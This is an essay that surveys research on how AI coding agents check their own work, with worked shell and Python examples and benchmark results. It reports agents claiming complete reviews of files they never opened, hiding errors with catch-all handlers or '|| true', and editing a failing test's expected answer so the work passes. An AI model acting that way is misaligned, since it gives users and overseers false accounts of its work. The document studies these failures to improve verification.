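| `wc -l report.csv` | The number of line breaks | Wrong, repeated or empty rows |
| `head -n 3 report.csv` | The first three lines | Anything after line 3, including a missing second half |
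| `grep "Total" report.csv` | The phrase occurs at least once | A wrong number beside it, or a phrase in the wrong place |

A line count is useful when the agent knows what the count should be. If the database holds 500 customers and the file has 312 lines, something went wrong, but an agent that didn't know to expect 500 couldn't tell that from the count.

The value of an existence check also depends on what created the file. In the Coq task from the first section, listing the folder was a good check because `coqc` leaves a compiled file only when it accepts the proof. Listing a file that the agent wrote itself shows only that the write worked. The Coq check could still pass wrongly if an earlier run had left a compiled file behind, so a careful agent deletes the old file first or checks the file's timestamp.

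### A setting inside a comment

Suppose a user asks an agent to turn on encryption in a backup program, whose settings file looks like this:

```ini
[backup]
folder = /srv/data
# Optional settings:
# encrypt = false
```

The program ignores any line that starts with `#`, which marks a comment. The agent replaces the old value with the new one and then searches for the setting's name:

```bash
sed -i 's/encrypt = false/encrypt = true/' settings.ini
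grep "encrypt" settings.ini
```

The search prints `# encrypt = true` and returns exit code zero, so the agent reports that encryption is on. But the line is still commented out, so the backups are unencrypted.

Searching for the name was a poor check because it would have succeeded before the edit too. Searching for the whole phrase `encrypt = true` fails on the original file and succeeds on the edited one, but that shows only that `sed` replaced some text. The agent took the phrase from its own edit, so if it had misspelled the setting as `encript`, it would have searched for the same misspelling and found it.

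Suppose an agent plans 1,000 edits, of which 700 are right and 300 are wrong, and 1% of each group never reach the file. Searching for the new text exposes the ten failed writes and succeeds on the other 990, of which 693 are right. A successful search raises the chance that the file is right from 69.3% to 70%.

`sed` gives no error and returns zero even when it finds nothing to replace, so searching the file afterwards is a sensible way to check that it changed something. An editing tool that stops with an error when the old text is missing makes even this search mostly redundant.

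The smallest check that exposes the commented setting needs one more character:

```bash
grep "^encrypt = true" settings.ini
```

The `^` requires the phrase to come at the start of a line. This search finds nothing and returns a nonzero code. A slightly longer check reads the file by the format's own rules, here with Python's standard parser for such files:

```python
import configparser
p = configparser.ConfigParser()
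p.read("settings.ini")
print(p.getboolean("backup", "encrypt"))
```

On the agent's file, this stops with an error because the `[backup]` part has no option called `encrypt`. It also catches a mistake that the `^` search misses, an active line under the wrong heading:

| Version of the file | `encrypt` | `encrypt = true` | `^encrypt = true` | Parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | found | not found | not found | error |
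| Agent's edit | found | found | not found | error |
| Active line under another heading | found | found | found | error |
| Correct | found | found | found | `True` |

The parser can't show that the backup program reads this file, or that it has reloaded its settings since the edit. To find out, the agent would have to make a backup and try to open it without the key. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) likewise requires a verifier, a model that checks another agent's work, to run the real product and observe the result, because "A clean read settles nothing". That seems too strict for a font setting, where the parser would be enough, but reasonable for a setting that protects people's data.

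Yang and colleagues found a case similar to the commented setting in real developer sessions. An agent had to add a tooltip, a small pop-up explanation, to several parts of a web application. It reported "7 locations updated", including a button on a chart, but that button had no tooltip. The agent had searched the chart's file for uses of the tooltip and found only the import, the line that makes the component available. Like `encrypt`, the component's name was present in a place where it had no visible effect. A search for the tag that puts the component on the page would have found nothing.

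Agents search program output in the same way. In another session, an agent ran Biome, which checks code formatting and style, and kept only the lines containing "Checked". This left one line: "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean", but a later run found a formatting error. Biome can print that summary alongside errors, so the line shows that Biome ran but not that the code passed.

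Some benchmark graders have the same weakness. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that agents could pass with fake packages, processes or binaries.

### When presence is the requirement

If a user asks for a licence file with a particular text, comparing the file with that text is a complete check, and nothing needs to run. Likewise, listing a folder is enough to confirm how many files it holds. In one of Yang and colleagues' sessions, an agent added four to-do files to a folder that held six, and reported that the number had gone from 6 to 14. When the user asked how, the agent listed the folder, counted ten files and corrected its record.

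Confirming delivery often means checking that the work is present in the right place, which running the program can't show. Another agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a shared repository and reported "Done". The user had wanted the changes in an existing pull request, which is a proposal to add code to a project. That pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy of the repository, and the agent had pushed to a different copy. The tests would have passed wherever the code ended up. The agent needed to check whether the pull request contained the new commit, which is how it eventually confirmed delivery.

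*ReCreate* describes a more extreme case, in which an agent fixed a bug in Django and its regression tests passed, but the patch it submitted was empty. A glance at the patch would have revealed this. An empty patch proves that the submission is wrong, although the presence of text is only weak evidence that a repair is correct.

Sometimes a directory listing is enough to confirm that a file exists but is hardly necessary. One agent reported that `npm install`, which downloads the packages a project needs, had created a file called `package-lock.json`. The file was absent beforehand and the installation succeeded, but the agent never looked for the file afterwards. Yang and colleagues accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file. Their automated detector flagged the claim as unconfirmed, which a directory listing would have prevented.

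A user may also want something removed, such as a password left in the code. If a search for the exact password finds nothing, the searched files no longer contain it in that form, unless the search was mistyped. The agent can rule out a typo by running the same search on the old version, where it should find the password.

### Reviews that leave files unopened

Reviewing somebody else's files requires reading them, but an agent can read only the beginning of a collection, just as `head` shows only the first lines of a file. If the agent never reaches a defective line, it will normally report no defect there.

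Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how much of the material agents read and how they described it. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios, each with defects that the researchers planted:

| Scenario | What the agent must produce | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | The main risks in a billing service | 100 | 4 |
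| Infrastructure review | What to fix first in a cloud configuration | 100 | 1 |
| Release check | A decision on whether to ship a payments service | 221 | 4 |
| Proof review | A decision on whether a set of proofs is ready | 240 | 3 |
| Sprint planning | A work plan from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 |

Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three involving code, which left 1,140 runs. The prompts asked agents to report how they had scoped their review. Every collection fit within every proprietary model's context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and the largest filled 76% of the smallest of these windows.

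A file counts as touched if the agent sees, in a tool's output, at least one line that appears in no other file. Printing the file or running a search that returns such a line counts, but seeing only the file's name does not. Lines seen by subagents, which are helpers that the main agent starts, also count. This check needs no judgment, because a program can compare the lines with the transcript. A language model then reads the agent's final report and the list of untouched files, and decides whether the agent admitted missing those files, did not mention them, or claimed a complete review.

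Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. In 622 of these runs (80.4%), the agent wrote a misleading report that either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. The share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. In the most extreme example that Smyth and colleagues reprint, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported reading all of them in full.

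In one release check, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had opened only 136 of them, and compiling a file does not show the agent what is in it. The agents had been asked about scope, so not mentioning the 85 unopened files seems misleading to me. Not everyone would call an omission misleading, and a stricter count would include only explicit false claims, which occurred in 409 of the 774 incomplete runs (52.8%).

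The rates apply to demanding reviews. The researchers made the collections large and spread the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

### Missed defects

For each planted defect, Smyth and colleagues recorded in advance every line needed to recognize it. They confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported the defect and stopped doing so once they had fixed it.

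| Type of review | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Incomplete and said so | 152 | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |
| Incomplete and did not mention it | 213 | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Incomplete but claimed to be complete | 409 | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |

Reviews that falsely claimed to be complete missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of those that touched every file. The false claim did not itself cause the misses, and the comparison mixes scenarios of different difficulty. Honest but incomplete reviews missed even more, partly because many were proof reviews, where defects are hard to spot, but their readers knew that some files remained unread.

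A second experiment, in which the researchers controlled how agents worked, gives better evidence that reading matters. Six models carried out another 1,200 reviews. They had to hand parts of the work to subagents in half of the reviews and were barred from doing so in the rest. Using subagents raised the average share of lines read from 67.0% to 87.3% and the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but there were far fewer incomplete reviews, so the number of misleading ones fell from 276 to 183.

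In the main experiment, agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had received all the lines needed to recognize it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. If we assume for simplicity that agents never report a defect that isn't there, a clean report has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.168, or about 6, in favor of the defect being absent when the agent read all of those lines. When it did not, the ratio is 1/0.982, or about 1.02, and the review was perfunctory for that defect.

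### Touching a file and reading it

A file counts as touched if the agent prints one line of it, so an agent that prints only the first distinctive line of each of the 240 proofs gets a full coverage score. Agents touched every file in 366 runs but read every measurable line in only about 220, or 19.3% of all runs. About four in ten of the runs with a full coverage score therefore left some lines unread, and 17.8% of them covered less than half of the lines.

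In one of these, GPT-5.6 Sol touched all 240 proofs, read 57% of the lines and reported "I read all 240". It still found all three defects. OverclaimBench doesn't count that report as a false claim, because it exempts runs that touch every file. The 67.9% is therefore a minimum for incomplete reading, and false claims of thorough reading are probably more common than the benchmark records.

An agent can leave some files unread without being careless. In one release check, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read about 100 files in full, chosen by risk, and had searched the other 120 or so for specific problems. Human reviewers also work this way, and the reader of the report knew what the check had covered. The agent had read all four files containing planted defects, but it reported only two of the defects.

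In the infrastructure review, the planted defect resembles the commented setting. The configuration includes an alarm meant to respond to a backlog in fraud detection, but the line `actions_enabled = false` stops it from acting. Someone who searches for the alarm will find it. In one run, Claude Fable 5 opened the alarm's file but didn't report the problem.

To study how this can happen, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. When the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in corrected form without mentioning the change. They suggest that the model may have recognized a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the proof as written. The faulty step was the only one in the file without a justification, yet the model stated in its approvals that every step had one.

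## Printing success messages and hiding errors

Searching a file for a phrase proves little when the agent put the phrase there itself. The same goes for a success message that an agent writes into its own test. Suppose an agent has to repair a function that applies a discount to a shopping basket. The function still ignores the discount, and the agent tests it with this script:

```python
from prices import total

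result = total([20, 30], percent_off=10)   # should be 45
print("Discounted total:", result)
print("All tests passed!")
```

The script prints `Discounted total: 50`, then `All tests passed!`, and returns exit code zero. The last line would be the same if the function returned 45 or a million, because nothing in the script compares `result` with the right answer. The message does carry a little information. Python stops at an uncaught error, so reaching the last line shows that the function ran without crashing, which makes the script a smoke test. One more line before the message makes it a test of the discount:

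```python
assert result == 45
```

On the broken function, the script now stops at the assertion with exit code one and never reaches the message.

A success message can include a number without showing that anything succeeded. *The model will tell you it worked when it didn't* (Leth, 2026) describes a website feature that notified search engines of changed pages and reported how many it had submitted. The feature counted attempts, all of which the search service was rejecting. Leth's notes showed that three features shipped that quarter had reported success that no one had verified. A test script that prints the length of its list of tests followed by "tests passed" has the same flaw.

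### Four ways to lose an error

A failed assertion helps only if the agent learns of it, either from the error message or from the exit code. Here is a shorter script, `check.py`:

```python
from prices import total
assert total([20, 30], percent_off=10) == 45
print("All tests passed!")
```

An agent can lose the error inside the script, by wrapping the assertion in a catch-all exception handler:

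```python
try:
    assert total([20, 30], percent_off=10) == 45
except Exception:
    pass
print("All tests passed!")
```

`except Exception` catches almost any error, including a failed assertion, and `pass` tells Python to carry on. An agent can also leave the script alone and lose the error in the command that runs it:

```bash
python check.py 2>/dev/null        # discards error messages
python check.py || true            # returns success whatever happened
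python check.py 2>&1 | tail -n 1   # shows only the last line of output
```

The last command is a pipeline, which feeds the output of one program into another. The shell normally returns the exit code of the pipeline's last program, here `tail`, which succeeds even if the test failed. On the broken function, the variants behave as follows:

| Variant | Output | Exit code | Correction | Corrected output | Corrected exit code |
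|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch-all handler | `All tests passed!` | 0 | Remove the handler | Full error message | 1 |
| Discarded error messages | Nothing | 1 | Remove `2>/dev/null` | Full error message | 1 |
| Forced success | Full error message | 0 | Remove the forced success | Full error message | 1 |
| Pipeline into `tail` | `AssertionError` | 0 | Run `set -o pipefail` first | `AssertionError` | 1 |

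Only the handler loses both the message and the exit code on its own. Each of the other variants leaves one for an attentive agent to notice, but combining the second and third leaves no output and an exit code of zero. Many programs print nothing when they succeed, so an agent could easily mistake that for a pass.

Printing the error in the handler only partly fixes the problem. With `print("Error:", error)`, the script would print `Error:` with nothing after it, then print that all tests passed. The error would be blank because this assertion has no message.

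These habits all have legitimate uses. A handler lets a script try the remaining cases after one fails, which is fine if the script counts the failures and returns a nonzero code at the end. Forcing success makes sense for a cleanup command that may find nothing to clean up. Agents pipe long output through `tail` to save space in the context window. The `pipefail` setting makes a pipeline fail if any program in it fails, but it can also report false failures, because a working program can return an error when `head` stops reading its output early.

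### A test command that ran nothing

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) reports agents masking an exit code in this way. The researchers planted eight small bugs in pyflow, a tool for analyzing Python programs. The project's instruction file, which Claude Code loads at the start of each session, gave `pytest tests/ifds` as a test command, but the developers had since moved those tests to another folder. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each tried every bug five times, for 80 runs in total.

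Pytest found no tests in the old folder and exited with an error. But every agent that ran the command piped the output through `tail` or `head`, so Claude Code recorded a success. In 64 of the 80 runs, at least one pytest call on the old folder ran no tests, and Claude Code flagged none of these calls as errors. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, such a call was the agent's first check of its repair. This never happened when Mehtiyev and colleagues corrected the instruction.

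In all 40 Sonnet runs, the output still showed that the folder was missing and that no tests had run. Haiku's output often lacked even this evidence, because Haiku discarded error messages in 16 of the 38 runs in which it used the old folder.

The harm was small. Agents fixed the bug in 79 of 80 runs, the same number as with the corrected instruction. Of the 78 runs that used the old folder, 76 later ran real tests. Sonnet needed about two extra tool calls per run. But the bugs were easy, the project had good tests, and most agents could still see that something had gone wrong. Agents often recover from errors they notice. *Failure as a Process* (2026), an analysis of command-line agents, found that 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error.

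Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest setting `pipefail`, but warn that it does not help when an agent hides the error. Whether it helps depends on how the agent hides the error. `2>/dev/null` alone does not change the exit code, so `pipefail` would still pass it on. `pipefail` would not help if the agent used a catch-all handler or `|| true`.

A harness can also refuse to let an agent treat a failed check as a success. *Relic* (2026) tried such a rule on 25 coding tasks, and the rule triggered 14 refusals. The harness recorded 933 checks in those runs and classed 370 as passes, 48 as failures and 515, more than half, as inconclusive. A harness with only the categories "error" and "no error" would have to count each inconclusive check as one or the other.

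A misleading exit code of zero can also make an agent abandon a good repair. In a case from *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), a command meant to edit a file matched no text, changed nothing and returned zero. When the tests kept failing, the agent concluded that its diagnosis was wrong and switched to a worse repair, although it had never applied the first one.

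Exit codes are dependable when nothing masks them. *SWE-Factory* compared the exit codes of test commands with a manual reading of the test reports. It excluded 33 of 1,059 environments, which had failed to build or had produced no valid exit code, and found complete agreement in the rest. The comparison counted any error as a failure, so it did not check whether the tests had started.

### Success messages in the surrounding software

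The software around an agent can hide errors too. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a release test that stored a program's exit code but never read it. The test checked that every item in one part of the program's output belonged to an expected set. When the program crashed, it printed nothing, so the test found no unexpected items and passed.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of one working agent system, describes an audit that printed "all invariants hold" after some of its checks had crashed. The summary counted only results marked "fail", but crashed checks were marked "error". Jeon's release gate, described earlier, had the same flaw. The study also found another 67 checks that passed for months without testing anything. The program looked for their code in the wrong field of a settings file, found none, and ran an empty string, which Python executes without an error.

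The builders discovered those empty checks when they deliberately broke something a new check should have caught, and the check still passed. *Bounded Loops* now runs its release test against a broken program to catch this kind of failure. An agent could test the shopping basket's checks the same way, by putting the old bug back and confirming that `All tests passed!` no longer appears.

### Exception handling in model-written code

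Several studies suggest that models often write code that hides errors, though the studies mostly examine finished programs. The largest, *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) by Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, ran automatic code checkers on 302,600 commits (saved sets of changes) marked as made with an AI coding assistant. Broad exception handling was the most frequent problem, with 41,374 cases, or 14.9% of all problems in Python code. In one case, which the project fixed within hours, Claude Code wrapped the loading of a data file in `try` and `except: pass`, so an unreadable file would go unnoticed.

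The count includes handlers that log the error, which is often reasonable. Liu and colleagues did not compare these commits with human ones, so their figures cannot show that models do this more often than people do. *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (2025) also lists overly general handlers among the ten most common problems left in GPT-4o's code after a round of improvement.

Columbia University's DAPLab built more than 15 applications with five coding tools and concluded in *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026) that agents "repeatedly choose to suppress errors". In a journal application, a button was supposed to produce an AI summary of the day's entry. The agent had used a placeholder instead of a real access key, so the request failed, and the user saw a ready-made sentence, "Today was a good day…". A default like this is harder to notice than a blank space because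 it looks like a result. If an agent tested the button by checking that text appeared, the test would pass.

The evidence is mixed, and the amount of error handling seems to depend heavily on the model and the kind of program. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) collected 450 scripts for construction safety from three older models. Only 3.3% of GPT-4o-Mini's scripts had any error handling, compared with 21.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 23.3% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The study counts missing error handling as a defect. It may be one in a finished product, but a test script without a handler at least stops when something goes wrong. Karpathy (2025), an AI researcher, blamed reinforcement learning for making models "mortally terrified of exceptions".

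Tests often don't run these handlers. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Moran (2026) examined 4,882 changes proposed by five coding agents and found that error-handling code was the least tested part, with up to 86.0% of it untested in Java and 81.0% in Python. A handler that hides an error can therefore go unnoticed even if the project's tests are otherwise good.

None of these studies measures how often agents hide errors while checking their own work. Liu and colleagues excluded test files. Mehtiyev and colleagues come closest, but they cover only one test command in one project.

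### What agents write in their test files

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines the contents of tests written by agents. It uses 3,000 published runs by six models that led the December 2025 rankings on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks screened by human reviewers. All the agents used mini-SWE-agent, a small harness whose only tool is a command line. Its instructions recommend testing edge cases but let the model decide whether to write a test file.

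Chen and colleagues counted a file as a test if the agent wrote the whole file and gave it a typical test name, such as `test_discount.py`. They then counted assertions and value-revealing prints in the last version of each file. An assertion is either Python's own `assert` or the equivalent in a testing framework. A value-revealing print is a `print` whose output depends at least partly on the running program. `print(result)` counts, but `print("All tests passed!")`, `print("Expected: 45")` and decorative lines of equals signs do not.

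The fixed success messages described above are therefore missing from the count, which cannot show how common they are. The rule also leaves out some genuine checks, such as this one:

```python
if result == 45:
    print("PASSED")
else:
    print("FAILED")
```

The script makes a real comparison but contains neither an assertion nor a value-revealing print. Models write tests in this style when asked. A prompt in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) tells a model to make every test print a fixed verdict and to confirm that each one prints "FAILED" on code that still has the bug. Chen and colleagues' figures therefore probably understate, by an unknown amount, how often test files compare results automatically.

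The averages below cover only tasks in which the agent wrote a test file. GPT-5.2 wrote too few to analyze.

| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks with a new test file | Assertions per task | Value-revealing prints per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.6% | 5.2 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 62.0% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.4% | – | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.6% | 3.1 | 20.0 |
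| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% | 6.3 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 88.4% | 3.5 | 17.4 |

The five models wrote 44,196 value-revealing prints and 8,796 assertions, a ratio of about five to one. All five wrote more prints on the tasks they failed than on those they solved, perhaps because harder tasks need more investigation.

The share of tasks in which a model wrote a new test file ranges from 2.4% to 98.6% across models, with no obvious relation to how many tasks they solved. GPT-5.2 almost never wrote one but solved nearly as many tasks as the top models. It may still have tested its work, since the count excludes existing tests and short scripts typed into the command line.

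Chen and colleagues sorted the assertions into four types. The examples here use the shopping basket, whose broken function returns 50 instead of 45:

| Type | Example | Share of assertions | On the broken function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanity: the value exists or has the right type | `assert result is not None` | 17.8% | passes |
| Property: the value has some feature | `assert result in (45, 50)` | 19.7% | passes |
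| Relational: the value lies in a range, or the program raises an expected error | `assert 0 <= result <= 50` | 5.2% | passes |
| Exact: the value equals the expected one | `assert result == 45` | 57.4% | fails |

More than half of the assertions are exact, the only type that catches this bug. But as in the earlier date example, which assertions catch a bug depends on the bug, and Chen and colleagues did not measure how many assertions fail on the original bug.

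They also sorted the prints. Between 70% and 78% of each model's prints show actual values, such as a function's result, and 3% to 7% show a summary, such as a list's length. The remaining 9,143 prints report an error or a status, or sit inside an exception handler. This is the closest figure to a count of the errors caught in agents' own tests, but it includes some prints that only report status and misses handlers that contain only `pass`, since they print nothing.

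Exit codes differed little between solved and failed tasks. On average, 19.8% of an agent's runs of its test files returned a nonzero code on tasks it solved, compared with 21.3% on tasks it failed. These figures include runs before the repair, when a good test should fail, so they are weak evidence about the agent's final check.

### Asking for more or fewer test files

Chen and colleagues then ran another 2,000 attempts with changed instructions. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file, and told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner to write none. Each model attempted the same 500 tasks as before.

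| Model | Instruction | Tasks where the agent switched as asked | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

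The number of solved tasks changed by 0 to 13, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Kimi used about half as many input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads, a rough measure of cost) when it wrote no test files.

GPT-5.2 solved the same number of tasks under both instructions, but it solved 27 that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. Because it attempted each task only once under each instruction, it is impossible to tell how much of this change came from the instruction and how much from chance.

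Writing tests may still make a difference. The 95% confidence interval for Kimi extends from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so a loss large enough to matter to users is still possible. Some of the new runs also used a different version of the harness or a different route to the model.

DeepSeek's results hint at a real loss. On the 373 tasks where it stopped writing test files, it failed 49 that it had solved before and solved 28 that it had failed before. Part of that gap may be an artifact, because DeepSeek's original runs had gone better on tasks where it wrote tests, and some of that lead would probably fade on a second attempt anyway.

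The experiment also changed only whether agents wrote test files, not what the files contained. Agents could still run the project's existing tests or print a value from the command line. If a test file consists mostly of prints, an agent may lose little by running the same prints from the command line instead. It is still unknown whether agents would do better with test files full of exact assertions.

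### Whether a print is a check

As with the printed dates earlier, printing a value can count as checking it if the agent compares the value with the right one. The five-to-one ratio looks damning only if printing does not count as checking.

Prints can also reveal errors that nobody thought to test for. If a function returns a list of months in which December appears twice and November is missing, the assertion `len(months) == 12` passes, but printing the list would show both mistakes. Prints are also useful before a repair, when the agent is still finding out what the program does and has no expected value to assert.

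When an agent prints a value, nothing forces it to compare that value with the correct one. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tests agents on long programming projects, describes an agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that saw NaN ("not a number") where the documentation required 0. The agent accepted NaN because the previous release behaved the same way, and it stopped with more than three hours left. An assertion that the value was 0, as documented, would have failed.

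Suppose an assertion would catch 80% of wrong work and never reject right work. Right work is then 1/0.2, or 5, times as likely to pass as wrong work. If the agent prints the same value instead and notices three out of four wrong values, it catches 60% of wrong work, and this likelihood ratio falls to 1/0.4, or 2.5. Confidence of 60% that the work is right would rise to 88% after a passed assertion and to 79% after a printed value that looked right.

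Reading becomes less reliable as output grows, and 34 prints per task is a lot to inspect after every edit.

Even when an assertion fails, an agent can dismiss the result. In a session from *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, an agent running on MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a pattern that finds dates in log files. In its tests, 32 passed and one failed. The agent decided that the failing test's expected answer was wrong and changed it. All 39 tests in a larger set then passed, but the grader rejected the work. In *Multi-step SWE*, a type checker flagged 11 methods in a program written by an agent running on Claude Fable 5.1, and the agent judged them acceptable.

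The assertion at least made the MiniMax agent edit its test, which left a visible trace in the transcript, whereas an agent that misreads a printed value may leave no trace. Chen and colleagues' counts don't show how often this happens, because they cover which statements agents wrote, not whether a printed value changed what an agent did next.

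## Writing tests that share the code's mistake

Even an exact assertion will pass on wrong work if its expected value comes from the program under test, or from the same misunderstanding as the code. A test can also miss a mistake because it runs a stand-in instead of the real code, or tries only cases that the mistake doesn't affect.

### One wrong formula, six tests

Suppose an agent has to write a function that gives a car's average speed over several legs of a journey, and it simply averages the speeds:

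```python
def average_speed(legs):              # each leg: (kilometres, km/h)
    return sum(speed for km, speed in legs) / len(legs)
```

For 60 km at 60 km/h followed by 60 km at 30 km/h, the function returns 45. But the two legs take one hour and two hours, so the car covers 120 km in three hours and averages 40 km/h. Here are six tests the agent might write. `trip_report` is a function in the same file that puts the average into a sentence.

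```python
trip = [(60, 60), (60, 30)]

assert average_speed(trip) == 45                  # copied from the output
assert average_speed(trip) == (60 + 30) / 2       # repeats the formula
assert average_speed([(60, 60), (60, 60)]) == 60  # equal speeds
assert 30 <= average_speed(trip) <= 60            # plausible range

with patch("trips.average_speed", return_value=40):   # stand-in
    assert trip_report(trip) == "Average speed: 40 km/h"

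assert average_speed(trip) == 120 / 3             # distance over time
```

| Test | On the wrong formula | On the right formula |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the output | passes | fails |
| Repeats the formula | passes | fails |
| Equal speeds | passes | passes |
| Plausible range | passes | passes |
| Stand-in | passes | passes |
| Distance over time | fails | passes |

The equal-speeds, range and stand-in tests are perfunctory checks for this mistake. The equal-speeds test runs every line of the function, so a coverage report would show 100%. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* found test suites with full coverage that caught only 4% of planted faults.

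An agent that always copies the expected value from the code's output, or repeats the code's formula in the test, gets a passing test whether the code is right or wrong. Had the function been correct, the agent would have copied 40, and that test would have passed too. The likelihood ratio of the pass is therefore 1. A test written this way from wrong code also rejects the right program, so it will fail when somebody corrects the formula.

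Copying output is appropriate when a programmer wants to reorganize working code without changing its behaviour. The programmer can record the old output first and compare the new output with it. This preserves whatever the program did before, including its bugs.

### Where the expected value comes from

Models write weaker tests when they can see faulty code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) compared tests that models generated after faulty code with tests they generated independently, and found that the former often repeated the faults in their assertions. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), summarizing earlier work on small programming tasks, reports that fault detection fell from 25% to about 14% when the tests were generated from faulty code. Even 25% is low, so hiding the code solves only part of the problem.

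An agent can carry the same misreading of the task into both the program and the tests, even if it writes the tests without looking at the code. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls this a common-mode failure, a term from research on redundant software, where two programs based on the same misreading fail on the same inputs.

More tests of the same kind cannot catch a misreading that the tests share with the code. Suppose that out of 1,000 programs, 800 are right, 100 contain a slip and 100 rest on a misreading. The agent's tests pass all the right programs and catch 80 of the slips but none of the misreadings. A program that passes is then 87% likely to be right, up from 80% before testing. Adding tests until they catch every slip would raise this to at most 89%. Using tests from an independent source instead, which caught 80% of each kind of fault, would raise it to 95%.

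*Coding Triangle* (2025) compared two kinds of self-generated test on programming problems. When the model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, its solutions passed up to 40% more often than on the real tests. When it generated random inputs and a correct program supplied the outputs, they passed at most 5% more often. Wrong expected outputs probably explain part of this difference, although random inputs may also cover cases that the model's own inputs miss. The models' own tests still caught some errors.

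Another comparison comes from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, in which four models wrote test suites from a specification alone. The suites then ran on a correct human implementation and on wrong implementations of the same request. Subtracting the published failure rates from 100% gives the share of wrong implementations that passed:

| Model | Correct human work that passed | Wrong work that passed | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
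|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 87.0% | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 49.2% | 0.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 31.5% | 1.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 16.5% | 2.6 |

For two of the four models, wrong work passed more often than correct work. A shared misreading would produce this pattern, but so would a specification that leaves details open, if the model and the human programmer fill them in differently. The figures are also rough, because those for wrong work cover only the 7 to 20 repositories where the model's own implementation was wrong, and the two columns do not cover the same set.

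*Accepted but Wrong* (2026), a study of repairs to programs after an outside library changes, found no sign that models are especially likely to miss their own errors. Tests from the model that wrote the repair let through 16.1% of its wrong repairs, compared with 18.7% for tests from other models. The test writer's capability mattered more than whether it had also written the repair.

This result is compatible with the harm from seeing faulty code. Each model's tests could be used on any model's repairs, so they were not fitted to one particular repair. The models also contributed mainly test inputs, so the comparison reflects which cases they choose more than which answers they expect. Even so, the result is evidence against assuming that a second model is enough to make a test independent.

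### Failed checks in finite element programs

Hidden misreadings are especially dangerous in scientific computing, where a wrong answer can look as plausible as a right one. Hamdi and colleagues tested six models on 17 finite element tasks, which cover problems such as permanently deforming metal, bending plates and vibrating structures. The models could run and revise their programs. Each model tried every task five times in the minimal harness described earlier and five times in OpenHands, a general-purpose harness. Of the 1,020 runs, 677 produced a correct program, 94 ended without a submission, and 249 submitted a program that failed the independent checks.

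The agents had checked their work in all 249 failed submissions. Three language models read the transcripts and labelled what was wrong with the checks, and a fourth settled the 145 cases where their labels differed. A submission could receive several labels.

| Weakness in the agent's checks | Submissions | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate coverage | 182 | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration program only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
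| Generic consistency checks | 175 | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took a symmetric matrix and correct rigid motion as proof that its formulas were right |
| Non-independent verification | 71 | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in both the program and the expected results |
| Test changed to fit the output | 30 | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress |
| Program changed after testing | 15 | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna submitted an untested revision |
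| Ineffective assertions | 11 | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the movement it was measuring |

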